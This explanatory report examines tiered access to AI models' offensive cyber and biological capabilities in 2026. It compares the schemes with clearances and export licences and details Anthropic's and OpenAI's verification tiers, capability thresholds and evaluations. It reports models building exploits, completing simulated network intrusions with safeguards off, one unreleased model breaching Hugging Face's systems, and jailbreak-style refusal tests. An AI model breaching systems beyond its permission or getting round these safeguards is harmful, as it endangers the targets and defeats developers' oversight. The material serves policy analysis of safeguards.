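# Tiered access to dangerous AI capabilities, modeled on security clearances and export licences

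## What clearances, compartments and export licences do, and what an AI model adds

Suppose a company employs a penetration tester to attack its own computer systems and report the weaknesses. She asks the AI model Claude to write working attack code for a flaw in a company server, and an automatic check blocks the request. The company applies to the *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), through which Anthropic, Claude's developer, vets security professionals. It submits proof of its identity, its testing team and its authority over the systems being tested. Anthropic, which aims to decide within two weeks, approves the application, and when the tester makes the same request again, it goes through.

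Under tiered access, the developer of an AI model sorts the model's abilities into tiers and decides who may use each tier and on what conditions. Developers do this because the same ability can help both attackers and defenders. Code that demonstrates a way into a server, for example, is as useful to an attacker as to a security tester. If developers banned the ability for everyone, defenders would lose a useful tool, but if they allowed it for everyone, attackers would get it too. OpenAI, Anthropic's main American competitor, runs a comparable scheme called Daybreak. Both companies had precedents to draw on, since governments have long decided who may learn their secrets and which foreign buyers may receive sensitive goods.

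### Clearance, compartment, licence

Government secrecy and export control involve three different decisions. To grant a security clearance, officials decide whether a person can be trusted with secrets up to a stated level. To admit that person to a compartment, a closed subset of secrets with its own list of approved readers, they decide whether the person needs those particular secrets. To issue an export licence, they decide whether a given item may go to a given recipient for a given use. The tester's employer met a mild form of each. Anthropic checked who the applicant was, limited the number of users, and restricted the permission to work on the employer's own systems.

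Security clearances rely on a scale of secrecy, which in the United States the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) bases on the harm a leak would do. An official marks information Confidential if its unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause damage to national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must be able to identify or describe that damage. Only information that the government owns, controls or has had produced for it can be classified this way. A model that a private company trains for its own customers therefore falls outside the scheme, and a developer who wants something similar has to copy the design.

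Under the order, a person who wants to read a classified file needs a clearance (a favourable finding of eligibility, based on vetting), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a "need-to-know", meaning a determination that the person requires that specific information for a lawful and authorized government task. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance who works on one country's missiles is not entitled to see the files on another's. A few senior officials, including the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create a special access program, which is the order's form of compartment. They must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the usual access criteria for its classification level are not enough. They must also keep the number of readers reasonably small and review each program every year.

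Export controls cover goods and know-how, much of it privately owned. An export licence is the government's permission to send a controlled item or technology to a named recipient for a stated use, so a company may be allowed to sell a machine to one foreign buyer but not to another. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country also counts as an export, called a "deemed export".

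In June 2026 the US government used these powers on AI models. According to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic on 12 June to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic suspended both models for all customers because complying selectively would have been difficult. As RUSI describes it, the directive was much blunter than a licence because it was based on nationality and didn't allow for judging what a recipient meant to do.

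### What the user of a model actually receives

A trained AI model is a set of files, the most important of which holds its weights. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023), a study for the Institute for Security and Technology, a US-based think tank, defines weights as the numeric values that specify how the model turns an input into an output. The developer sets the weights by training the model on a vast number of examples, adjusting them a little each time until the outputs come close to the desired ones. Everything the model can do, harmless or hazardous, depends on its weights. Anyone with a copy of them and powerful enough computers can run the model. They can also train it further, which is called fine-tuning, and may remove its safeguards in the process.

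Most users of a leading model never hold its weights. They send requests to the developer's computers, either from a website or from their own programs through an application programming interface (API). The developer can screen these requests and the model's answers with a classifier, a separate automatic check that labels a request or an answer and can block it. Such a block differs from a refusal by the model. In its troubleshooting guide for Daybreak users, OpenAI distinguishes system-level safety messages, which stop, slow or reroute a request before completion, from cases in which the model responds but declines to help. This distinction is useful for building access tiers because a developer can relax an external check for one approved customer and keep it in force for everyone else, without training a second model.

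Classifiers also mislabel requests. In April 2026, Anthropic's new cyber checks flagged a Claude user's question about configuration options for git hooks, small scripts that programmers attach to their version-control software. Helton (2026) recounts in *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* that the error message classed the question as a violation and pointed to the verification programme. As Helton describes it, nothing in the request amounted to an attack. Tiers built on classifiers will send some people to vetting who don't need a higher tier.

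An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download. Its users can run it without the developer's API, and without the developer's classifiers.

### Degrees of release, and the trial with GPT-2

Several arrangements fall between a model that nobody outside the company can use and one that anyone can download. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) orders them in six levels, using releases from 2018 to 2022.

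| Level | What outsiders receive | Example | What the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing, or at most a finished product built on the model | DeepMind's Gopher | Everything |
| Gradual or staged | One version after another, over a set period | OpenAI's GPT-2 | The pace, though not the versions already out |
| Hosted | Simple questions and answers on the developer's servers | Midjourney | Who uses the model, and for how long |
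| API | Requests from the user's own programs, sometimes supervised fine-tuning | OpenAI's GPT-3 | The same, with tracking of activity and limits on volume |
| Downloadable | The weights, without some other parts such as the training data | Meta's OPT-175B | At most, who may download |
| Fully open | Weights, code, training data and documentation | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community | Nothing |

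People often call both of the last two levels "open-source". *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) distinguishes them because the benefits and risks depend on which components the developer gives away. For access tiers, the decisive component is the weights. Brammer later refined the scale to seven levels and separated gated downloads, for which users must apply or register, from ungated ones. Staged release doesn't fit neatly on either scale because it describes a timetable more than a degree of access. A staged model may end up fully downloadable, as GPT-2 did.

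That release was the first prominent trial of a middle course. *Better language models and their implications* (OpenAI, February 2019) presented a language model that could write coherent paragraphs after being trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI withheld the full model out of concern about malicious uses and published a much smaller one. In May the company changed its plan and announced a "staged release" of successively larger versions, as MIT Technology Review reported. The February version was 8 per cent of the full model's size and the next was about a quarter. Meanwhile, selected research institutions studied the full model under agreements with OpenAI. In November the company released the last of the four sizes, which had 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), and opened its weights to all.

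OpenAI judged both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating and said they had led to a better understanding of possible misuse, though it was assessing its own experiment. It acknowledged that other groups had published larger language models by the time of the final release, but it kept to its schedule partly to give later developers a complete test case. The nine months allowed time for study, but by the end the delay can have kept little from a determined propagandist.

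### Structured access

In *Structured Access* (2022), Toby Shevlane, then at the University of Oxford, found a deeper fault in the method used to release GPT-2. He classed the release as "selective disclosure", which means publishing some information about a system and holding back the rest. A smaller GPT-2 wrote less convincing fake news, but it was also worse at everything else, so limiting its size was a very imprecise way to control its use. OpenAI also could not stop people from altering a version once they had it on their own machines.

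Shevlane argues that "how-to" information is hard to share in part. A government can tell an ally one fact about its arsenal and withhold another, but it cannot so easily share half of a weapon blueprint in a way that permits only peaceful uses. Half may be too little to build anything, and if it is enough, the reader can build whatever they like. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not get replies from it unless they found substitute code online, and then the chatbot had all its original faults.

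Shevlane proposed instead that developers let people use a model without giving them a copy of it. Under this approach, called structured access, the developer uses technical and often bureaucratic means to control how users interact with an AI system. The aim is to prevent harmful use and to stop users from getting round the restrictions by modifying or reproducing the system. Shevlane compares structured access to a keycard that opens certain rooms of a building.

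A developer can build restrictions on use into the software or into the procedure around it. To prevent a language model from being used for medical diagnosis, a developer could remove medicine from the training data, which would make the model worse for everyone, or vet users and turn away those who want it for diagnosis. Shevlane's early example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which was available to approved users through an API. OpenAI treated some uses as generally safe (extracting keywords from a passage), banned others (spam), and judged the rest case by case. The chapter also mentions that a developer "could offer tiered access for different types of actors", which is close to what the tester encountered at Anthropic. There was also a precedent outside computing, in that laboratories that synthesize DNA to order have to screen the orders and supply only molecules that look safe to make.

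An obvious objection to tiered access is that the company controls it. Shevlane accepts that developers might decide badly or in their own commercial interest, but answers that governments or independent bodies could set the standards for who gets what access. Shevlane also argues that open release spreads power less than its defenders suppose. It lets each user run the technology but gives them no say in how others run it, and many AI tools mainly strengthen those who already have authority, money or data, just as selling handcuffs more widely would not give ordinary people the power of arrest. The argument about open release has some force, but the one about outside standards depends on institutions that hardly exist. Four years later, RUSI found that developers were still setting the terms of access ad hoc, with no shared standard across the industry.

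### A secret and a service

The Obama administration's order defines "access" as the ability or opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information, whereas access to a hosted model is the ability to have it do work. This difference explains most of what can and cannot carry over from government secrecy to AI.

Once an official has briefed a cleared person on a secret, the government cannot make that person forget it. It can withdraw the clearance, dismiss the person or prosecute, and it can keep the information formally classified even after a leak. But nearly all the protection has to come from the judgment made before the briefing and the fear of punishment afterwards.

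A developer that hosts its model has more control, because every request arrives on its own computers. It can keep a record, limit the number of queries, block an account, or withdraw an ability from all users at once. It can also correct a mistake in its vetting. When OpenAI discovered a technical fault in the way it verified individual Daybreak users, it removed access from the affected accounts and invited their holders to reapply. A ministry that found the same fault in its clearance procedure could stop showing those people new files, but it would have to assume that they remembered the ones they had already seen.

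Withdrawing access prevents only future use. Users keep the answers they have already received, so the tester would still have the attack code from her first approved week if Anthropic later withdrew her access. Approved users can also share their login details or their screens, as Solaiman points out. With enough answers, a user can train a new model to imitate the old one, which is called distillation. Shevlane suggested quotas on queries to guard against this. Cutting someone off is therefore more useful the earlier the developer notices that something is wrong.

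Once a model's weights leave the developer's computers, controlling them is like keeping a secret. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of open-weight AI, describes public releases as impossible to recall, with safeguards that users can bypass by fine-tuning. Restricting the download to chosen people helps only as long as none of them shares the file. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to researchers it approved case by case. Brammer recounts that the weights were circulating online one week after the company began taking requests.

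A copied model is worse than a leaked document in one way, because it will keep answering new questions for whoever runs it, while the document contains a fixed set of facts and goes out of date. But a large model needs hardware that few private individuals own, which makes the copy less dangerous than a secret a spy can carry in his head. The hardware barrier was already falling in 2023, when Brammer observed that developers were increasingly releasing models that were both small and powerful.

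## Deciding which capabilities to restrict and for how long

A developer that wants to restrict a model's capability has to name the harm it fears, test whether the model could cause it, check whether people can already get the same help elsewhere, decide who may use the capability in the meantime, and set a date to review the decision. American officials who classify a document must similarly describe the damage a leak would do and set a date or an event that ends the secrecy. If they can't settle on anything earlier, the default is ten years, or up to 25 for more sensitive material. AI developers have put most of their effort into naming harms and testing for them, and very little into setting review dates.

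### From a harm to a threshold

A capability threshold is the measured level of ability at which a developer applies stricter rules to a model. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two, "High" and "Critical". A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. OpenAI broadly describes High capability as amplifying existing routes to severe harm and Critical capability as opening new ones.

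In cybersecurity both levels turn on exploits, pieces of code that use a software flaw to break in, and especially on "zero-day" exploits, which use flaws the software's maker doesn't yet know about. OpenAI counts a model as High if it can build working zero-day exploits that operate remotely against well-defended systems, or if it gives meaningful help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial plants. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

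- without human intervention, it can find and build working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems"; or
- given only a high-level goal, it can devise a novel attack on hardened targets and carry it out from start to finish.

Classifications such as Top Secret are based on the damage that disclosure could cause. OpenAI bases its levels on what a model can do and leaves readers to infer the damage. This makes the levels easier to test, but they depend heavily on how words such as "many" and "hardened" are interpreted. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, called the High cyber threshold vague and said the Critical one sounded extremely high, but a model reached it less than a year and a half later. Outsiders can debate OpenAI's wording, but they can't examine the US government's threshold under a June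 2026 executive order because it is classified.

### The case for rating GPT-6 Astra Critical

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical capability in a forthcoming model, Astra. OpenAI immediately tightened its controls and paused internal work that didn't meet them. Under the Obama administration's order, by contrast, an official in significant doubt about whether to classify information must not classify it, and one in doubt about the level must choose the lower. Restricting when in doubt, as OpenAI did, will tend to bring restrictions in early, but it is defensible for a hosted model. The company can lift a restriction in a day, and its customers have no claim on the model comparable to the public's claim on government papers.

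OpenAI confirmed the finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026) and released the model two days later. The evidence is in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), and the benchmark scores are the least persuasive part of it. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, into working attacks. But Astra had probably seen some of the answers in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and broke in using a different one it recalled from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. Astra still did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days during the test.

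OpenAI's security experts also tested Astra on real, widely used software. They supervised for safety and checked the results, but were not allowed to offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had developed a browser attack that escaped the sandbox (the barrier meant to confine a web page's code) and ran commands on the computer. The experts then noticed that the browser build they had used lacked some of the public version's protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to that version. On a hardened operating system, Astra went from an ordinary user's account to full control within 12 hours.

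Irregular, an outside security company that evaluates AI models, gave Astra 226 challenges on real software and hardware. Astra solved 86, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, says that success on the challenges graded Hard rose from 17 to 39 per cent, but neither model solved any in the top grade, Elite. Irregular also saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. OpenAI's first condition requires exploits in "many" hardened systems, and the rating looks generous on that condition alone, because the September evidence consists of exploits in a browser, an operating system and a collection of softer targets.

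The best support for the second condition came three months later from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of 12 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the other, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reported. The later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12.

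*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test on the network of a fictional research company. The models started on a machine connected to the network, but had no login, and had to recover the scrambled form of one administrator's password. They received no guidance beyond that objective. The median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with $429 and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra.

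AISI attached a long list of conditions:

- It had switched off the models' safeguards.
- The network ran automated protection software, but nobody was watching for intruders or responding to them.
- AISI had disabled a set of Windows defences that did not work well in the simulation.
- The software lacked patches from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services and no real users.
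- A mistake in a router's settings let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines.

The disabled safeguards don't weaken the case for restricting the model, because a threshold is supposed to measure what it could do without them. The case is weaker, though, because the router mistake let the models skip a stage of the attack and because there were no defenders. An alert security team might well have noticed something in 15 hours. Even so, the models had to invent their route, which is close to what the second condition describes. By then OpenAI was revising the definition. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the framework, after another of its unreleased models had breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

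### What people can already get

A dangerous capability is worth restricting only if the model lets users do more than they could without it. Biosecurity researchers call this difference "uplift" and measure it by giving one group an AI model and another only the internet. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) review the results in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*. A test of GPT-4 with 100 participants found at most a mild, statistically insignificant gain in accuracy on questions about creating biological threats. In a later randomized study of 153 participants, novices with models from mid-2025 were not significantly better at completing laboratory tasks. But for biological analysis done at a computer, a 2026 study found that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet.

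This suggests restricting help with digital design and analysis before general laboratory advice, though the point is contested. One analysis that Chan and colleagues cite argues that researchers have overstated how much of a barrier hands-on skill is, and that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Uplift also depends on the user, so a single score can't capture it. A lone amateur gains information but still has to do the laboratory work, while a state programme may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute terms, because it has the staff and equipment to use a modest improvement.

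The baseline also moves, sometimes without any new model. In September 2026 the American consultancy and defence contractor Booz Allen ranked 18 models on breaking into a live network, and only Claude Mythos finished. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap harness, the software that lets a model plan and use tools, then closed the gap. A developer that compares its new model only with other models without a harness will overestimate how far ahead it is.

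### Whole models or single abilities

Once an ability passes these tests, the developer has to decide what the tier applies to. In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) apply it to the entire model. Their lowest tier, for learning, is deliberately limited in ability and open to anonymous users. A middle tier, for research and development, requires registration and identity checks that tighten as models become more capable. The top tier, for models at or near the frontier, admits only vetted organizations and records what they do. A model's tier depends on its capability, its autonomy, the field in which people use it, and its declared purpose and safety record. If these factors indicate different tiers, the highest one applies, so a developer can't move a powerful model down by calling it educational. Toh and Jain want an independent evaluation body to set the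 tiers.

Astra shows the difficulty. OpenAI rated it Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. Under the highest-tier rule, the cyber rating would put the whole model in the top tier, so even an accountant who wanted help with a spreadsheet would have to belong to a vetted organization. OpenAI instead released Astra broadly and limited its advanced cyber abilities to a small group. The threshold for MAIAM's top tier also shifts over time, because "near the frontier" describes a model's rank among its rivals, which is a poor guide to the harm it could do.

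The alternative is to tier the abilities one by one. In cybersecurity the best-developed version is "differential access", a strategy for giving defenders a head start over attackers. Developers promote low-risk abilities widely, release medium-risk ones to selected defenders under controls, and limit the most dangerous to a few organizations. They choose those few based on how securely an organization could handle the ability and how many others depend on that organization. A company that maintains widely used software would rank well above a rural hospital with one overworked technician, because the company's repairs protect all its customers. The hospital may need the help most, but it would usually have to get that help through a supplier or a security firm.

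In biology, Chan and colleagues describe a series of distinct achievements, from predicting what a protein does, through designing proteins and whole genomes, to producing a viable organism and finally one with hazardous properties. They want evaluations to focus on the abilities tied to large-scale harm, which would exclude most protein design.

The weakness of both approaches is that they assume a developer can separate one ability from another. Finding a flaw in order to repair it is also the first step in an attack. In biology, software that connects a model to outside tools can enable help that the model alone would withhold. Models also fail to refuse some forbidden requests. On OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to get round its rules, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of forbidden cyber requests, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, leaving the rest for other safeguards to catch. For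 a hosted model, these faults are still preferable to locking out ordinary users such as accountants. MAIAM's approach is better suited to downloadable weights, because anyone who receives them receives every ability at once.

### How long a restriction can last

Let L be the number of months between the release of a restricted model and the release of the first open-weight model that matches it on the restricted ability. After L months, anyone can download a model with that ability without vetting, so the restriction gives defenders a head start of at most L months. If they wait *a* months for access, they have L − *a* months left to find flaws, write fixes and get people to install them.

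AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* has the latest measurements, from tests in mid-2026. It compares two Chinese open-weight models with earlier closed ones on 70 short tasks and on the simulated network that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete.

| Open-weight model | Test | Nearest closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
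| GLM-5.2 | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Simulated network | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |

AISI put the gap between the best open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. If the same lag holds, an open-weight model will match its cyber abilities between early January and early April 2027. A defender who gets access a month after release would have three to six months to use it before then. That one-month wait takes up a quarter of a 4-month lag but only a tenth of a 10-month lag, so fast vetting matters more as open-weight models catch up.

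L is an upper limit because theft, a rival developer with looser rules or a better harness could end the advantage sooner. The figure for Astra could also be too low, since AISI cautioned that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the unusually large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. Cost won't extend the advantage by much. A long run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, so the testers asked again.

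No comparable figure exists for biology, and AISI warns against applying its own to other fields. For many specialized tools, L is already zero. Chan and colleagues cite a survey in which 61.5 per cent of the biological AI tools classed as potentially dangerous were fully open-source, with no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easily people could get it. When a tool is already freely available, restricting the same function in a hosted model would mostly inconvenience that model's customers. A later checkpoint, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, would be more useful.

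In its September statement, OpenAI promised to keep adjusting Astra's safeguards and to expand access through Daybreak, but it set no date. A developer could follow the classifier's rule and name both a date and an event for ending a restriction. Based on these figures, the date would be about four months after release, and the event would be an independent test in which an open-weight model matched the restricted one.

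### The cost of restricting too much

Government secrecy labels can cover more information than they need to, or stay in place too long. In 2004 Carol Haave, a senior Pentagon security official, told a House subcommittee that perhaps half of classified information did not need to be classified, though this was a guess. A federal panel that hears appeals against refusals to declassify has released more text in a clear majority of the documents it has reviewed. But people choose which refusals to appeal, so the panel's record can't show how much classified information overall is needlessly withheld.

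Justice Potter Stewart described the harm of overclassification in the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, writing that "when everything is classified, then nothing is classified". A clerk who sees the Secret stamp on trivial papers every day learns that it is a poor guide to danger, and grows careless with the papers that matter. In 1997 a federal commission on secrecy under Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan concluded that the government could protect its important secrets better if it kept fewer of them.

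AI developers have similar incentives to restrict too much. OpenAI rated Astra High in biology as a precaution, after it scored above the thresholds on three of four tests. On one of these, a test of hands-on laboratory knowledge, Astra answered only 63 per cent correctly against a threshold of 80, but OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers, which raised the score to 90. This avoids underestimating a model trained to refuse, but it can also make a model that refuses more often look more dangerous. OpenAI also thinks that two of the four tests may have become too easy to be informative.

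OpenAI admitted that Astra's cybersecurity safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately intended. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Fried, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged the limits would prevent some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to repair security weaknesses. A government clerk who loses respect for classification stamps has no other archive to consult, but a security engineer whose harmless requests keep failing can download GLM-5.2, and the developer can then no longer see the engineer's work.

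### Restricting a finding instead of an ability

Sometimes the danger is a single result that a model has already produced. In early December 2026 The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and confine further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, issued on 5 December, the companies did not announce a pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks.

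Government secrecy methods are better suited to findings than to abilities, because the people who know a finding can choose whether to disclose it, and the secrecy can end once the weak code is replaced. But the government can't classify a private company's own findings or models, so the NSA had to ask for secrecy.

In the late 1970s, university researchers began to publish serious work on cryptography. In 1978 the US government imposed a secrecy order on a patent application by the computer scientist George Davida, then withdrew it after protests. The Public Cryptography Study Group, a panel of academics convened by the American Council on Education, recommended a compromise in 1981. Authors would voluntarily send manuscripts to the NSA before publication, but neither they nor their publishers would have to accept its objections. Davida, a member of the panel, dissented from the recommendation.

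The NSA then had to persuade scattered professors one manuscript at a time, whereas now it can call two companies. But the companies' agreement would achieve less than the professors', because another developer's model may find the same weakness. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser made this argument in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026). She favours careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories.

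## The access programmes running in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI both restrict access to their models' strongest hacking abilities and publish entry rules detailed enough for most applicants to tell which tier they would qualify for. Anthropic's tiers differ mainly in the work they permit. OpenAI's tiers also differ by model, so an approved user can have looser safeguards on one model than on a newer one.

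### Anthropic's three tiers

Between April and October 2026, Anthropic ran two schemes in parallel. Project Glasswing gave selected organizations access to its Mythos models, and the Cyber Verification Program loosened the safeguards on its Opus and Sonnet models for vetted security professionals. On 6 October, Anthropic announced that it was combining the two into three tiers, all of which include Mythos (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026). Users don't need a tier to have Claude review code, patch known flaws or sort security alerts. The tiers are for work that the ordinary safeguards block, such as analysing malware or red-teaming, in which testers simulate attacks to probe an organization's defences.

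| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals | Organizations | Organizations |
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether reported flaws are real | Authorized penetration testing and red-teaming, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorized attacks on critical infrastructure, research into the most severe techniques |
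| Approved users | No default limit, but an individual's access covers only that person | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence | Identity or business check, description of the work | Also proof of an established testing team or business | Authority to test such systems, and a list of tasks that Red Team Access doesn't allow |
| Security controls | Multi-factor login, API keys replaced every seven days | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | The Red Team controls, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |

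The penetration tester who wanted attack code for her company's server needs Red Team Access. Only members of the team named in the application can use the upper two tiers. In the Claude Console, where companies manage their API access, every administrator also counts toward the company's user limit. If a company exceeds that limit, Anthropic cuts off all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

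Anthropic reviews each new applicant to the Specialized tier in depth with the US government. The tier is meant for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight software and transfers between banks. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify an applicant, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most infrastructure operators.

Some activities remain off limits in every tier:

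- mass destruction of data or devices
- denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working
- physical damage
- extortion
- election interference
- any request with a stated malicious purpose

Approval doesn't loosen the safeguards in other fields either, so a hospital's red team gets no extra help with biology.

The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports how the tiers performed on CyScenarioBench, a set of 50 cybersecurity tasks. Without programme access, Claude Opus 5.5's safeguards blocked every task at the first prompt. They blocked 46 tasks with Defense Access and none with Red Team Access, where the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. Defense Access therefore adds little for work of this kind, while Red Team Access is close to unrestricted. Anthropic takes a much larger risk when it moves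 an applicant from Defense to Red Team than when it admits one to Defense, which fits the large difference in the evidence it asks for. The test can't show what Specialized Access adds, because the safeguards already blocked nothing at the Red Team tier.

Anthropic keeps a record of members' requests and Claude's answers so that it can look for misuse. This is a drawback for security teams, because the record may describe weaknesses they haven't yet fixed. Organizations that already have an exemption from data retention for the Fable or Mythos models can keep that exemption for internal work. Anthropic also plans to let eligible organizations store the data in cloud systems they control.

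The login rules for Defense Access tighten on 15 December 2026. Until then, users can log in with any multi-factor method, and programs can connect with API keys, which work like passwords, as long as the keys expire within seven days. After that date, Defense users will need a phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware key that a fake login page can't copy, and Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived API keys. It recommends that programs instead prove which system they are running on and receive a short-lived credential. The change matters because anyone who steals a key gets the approved company's access without any vetting.

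Anthropic's instructions for the upper two tiers conflict on API keys. The application checklist calls for replacing them at least every seven days, but under the set-up steps, administrators turn them off. Applicants would do well to plan to work without API keys.

### From Trusted Access to Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI began with a pilot framework based on identity and trust, described in *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), which it published on 5 February with the model GPT-5.3-Codex. The framework included an invitation-only programme for researchers who needed more permissive models. OpenAI considered who was asking because it couldn't tell from a request to find flaws whether the person meant to repair the code or attack it.

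By August OpenAI's scheme was called Daybreak and had two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models with fewer refusals. Daybreak Red adds models trained specifically for cybersecurity and permits penetration testing and exploit development. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) noted that many defenders had faced high refusal rates on leading models, and that the change came days after OpenAI delayed Astra.

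What a member can do depends on both the tier and the model:

| Model | No Daybreak access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.2 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
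| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after separate approval |

A Blue member who switches from GPT-6 Sol to the stronger Astra therefore goes back to the same safeguards as the general public. OpenAI is working on extending the looser safeguards on Astra to Blue members. For now, most defenders have to choose between a more capable model and one with looser safeguards. Anthropic avoids this by giving all three tiers the same models.

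OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber on 5 November (*GPT‑6 Cyber*). It trained the model to find exploitable flaws and confirm that they are real, while staying within the limits a researcher sets. An organization with Red approval needs a second approval from OpenAI to use the model. By default, API requests to the model must also come from approved network addresses.

Under OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, an organization fills in a form, and the identity-checking company Persona verifies the business. OpenAI then checks eligibility and suitability itself. Organizations in Red must also enforce single sign-on, so that employees log in through one account the employer controls.

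Approval takes effect only once an administrator switches Daybreak on for particular users or projects. In Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, people who log in through ChatGPT must also turn it on themselves before making a request. This precaution is sensible because an approved engineer spends much of the day on work that doesn't need looser safeguards.

### Three applicants

Anthropic would offer Defense Access to a lone bug hunter, who looks for flaws in other companies' products and reports them for a reward. This tier covers independent bug-bounty research as long as she follows the rules of each company's reward scheme. She needs a paid plan, a government-issued photo ID and a description of her work, and Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. At OpenAI, she could apply for Daybreak Blue if she is at least 18 and has a paid plan. She would also have to verify her identity, switch to a stricter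 form of account security that disables passwords, and register a physical security key.

She would probably still not get everything she needs. Companies often want a working exploit before they pay for a serious flaw, and both developers put exploit development in tiers that individuals can't apply for. OpenAI has made exceptions for some individuals, but people can't apply for one.

She might reach a higher tier with the same skills by registering a business, because Anthropic's rules are less strict for companies. A testing firm can support an application for Red Team Access with one recent credit in its own name in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. The firm would still have to meet the Red Team security controls, and Anthropic doesn't promise to approve everyone who has the right evidence.

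Now take a testing firm with five employees, two years in business and no CVE credits or industry accreditation. Anthropic would consider it for Red Team Access if it could show all of the following:

- a business registration at least a year old
- public information about its testing services
- at least two testers with certificates in offensive security
- a redacted contract, a redacted test report or a client's reference from the past 12 months

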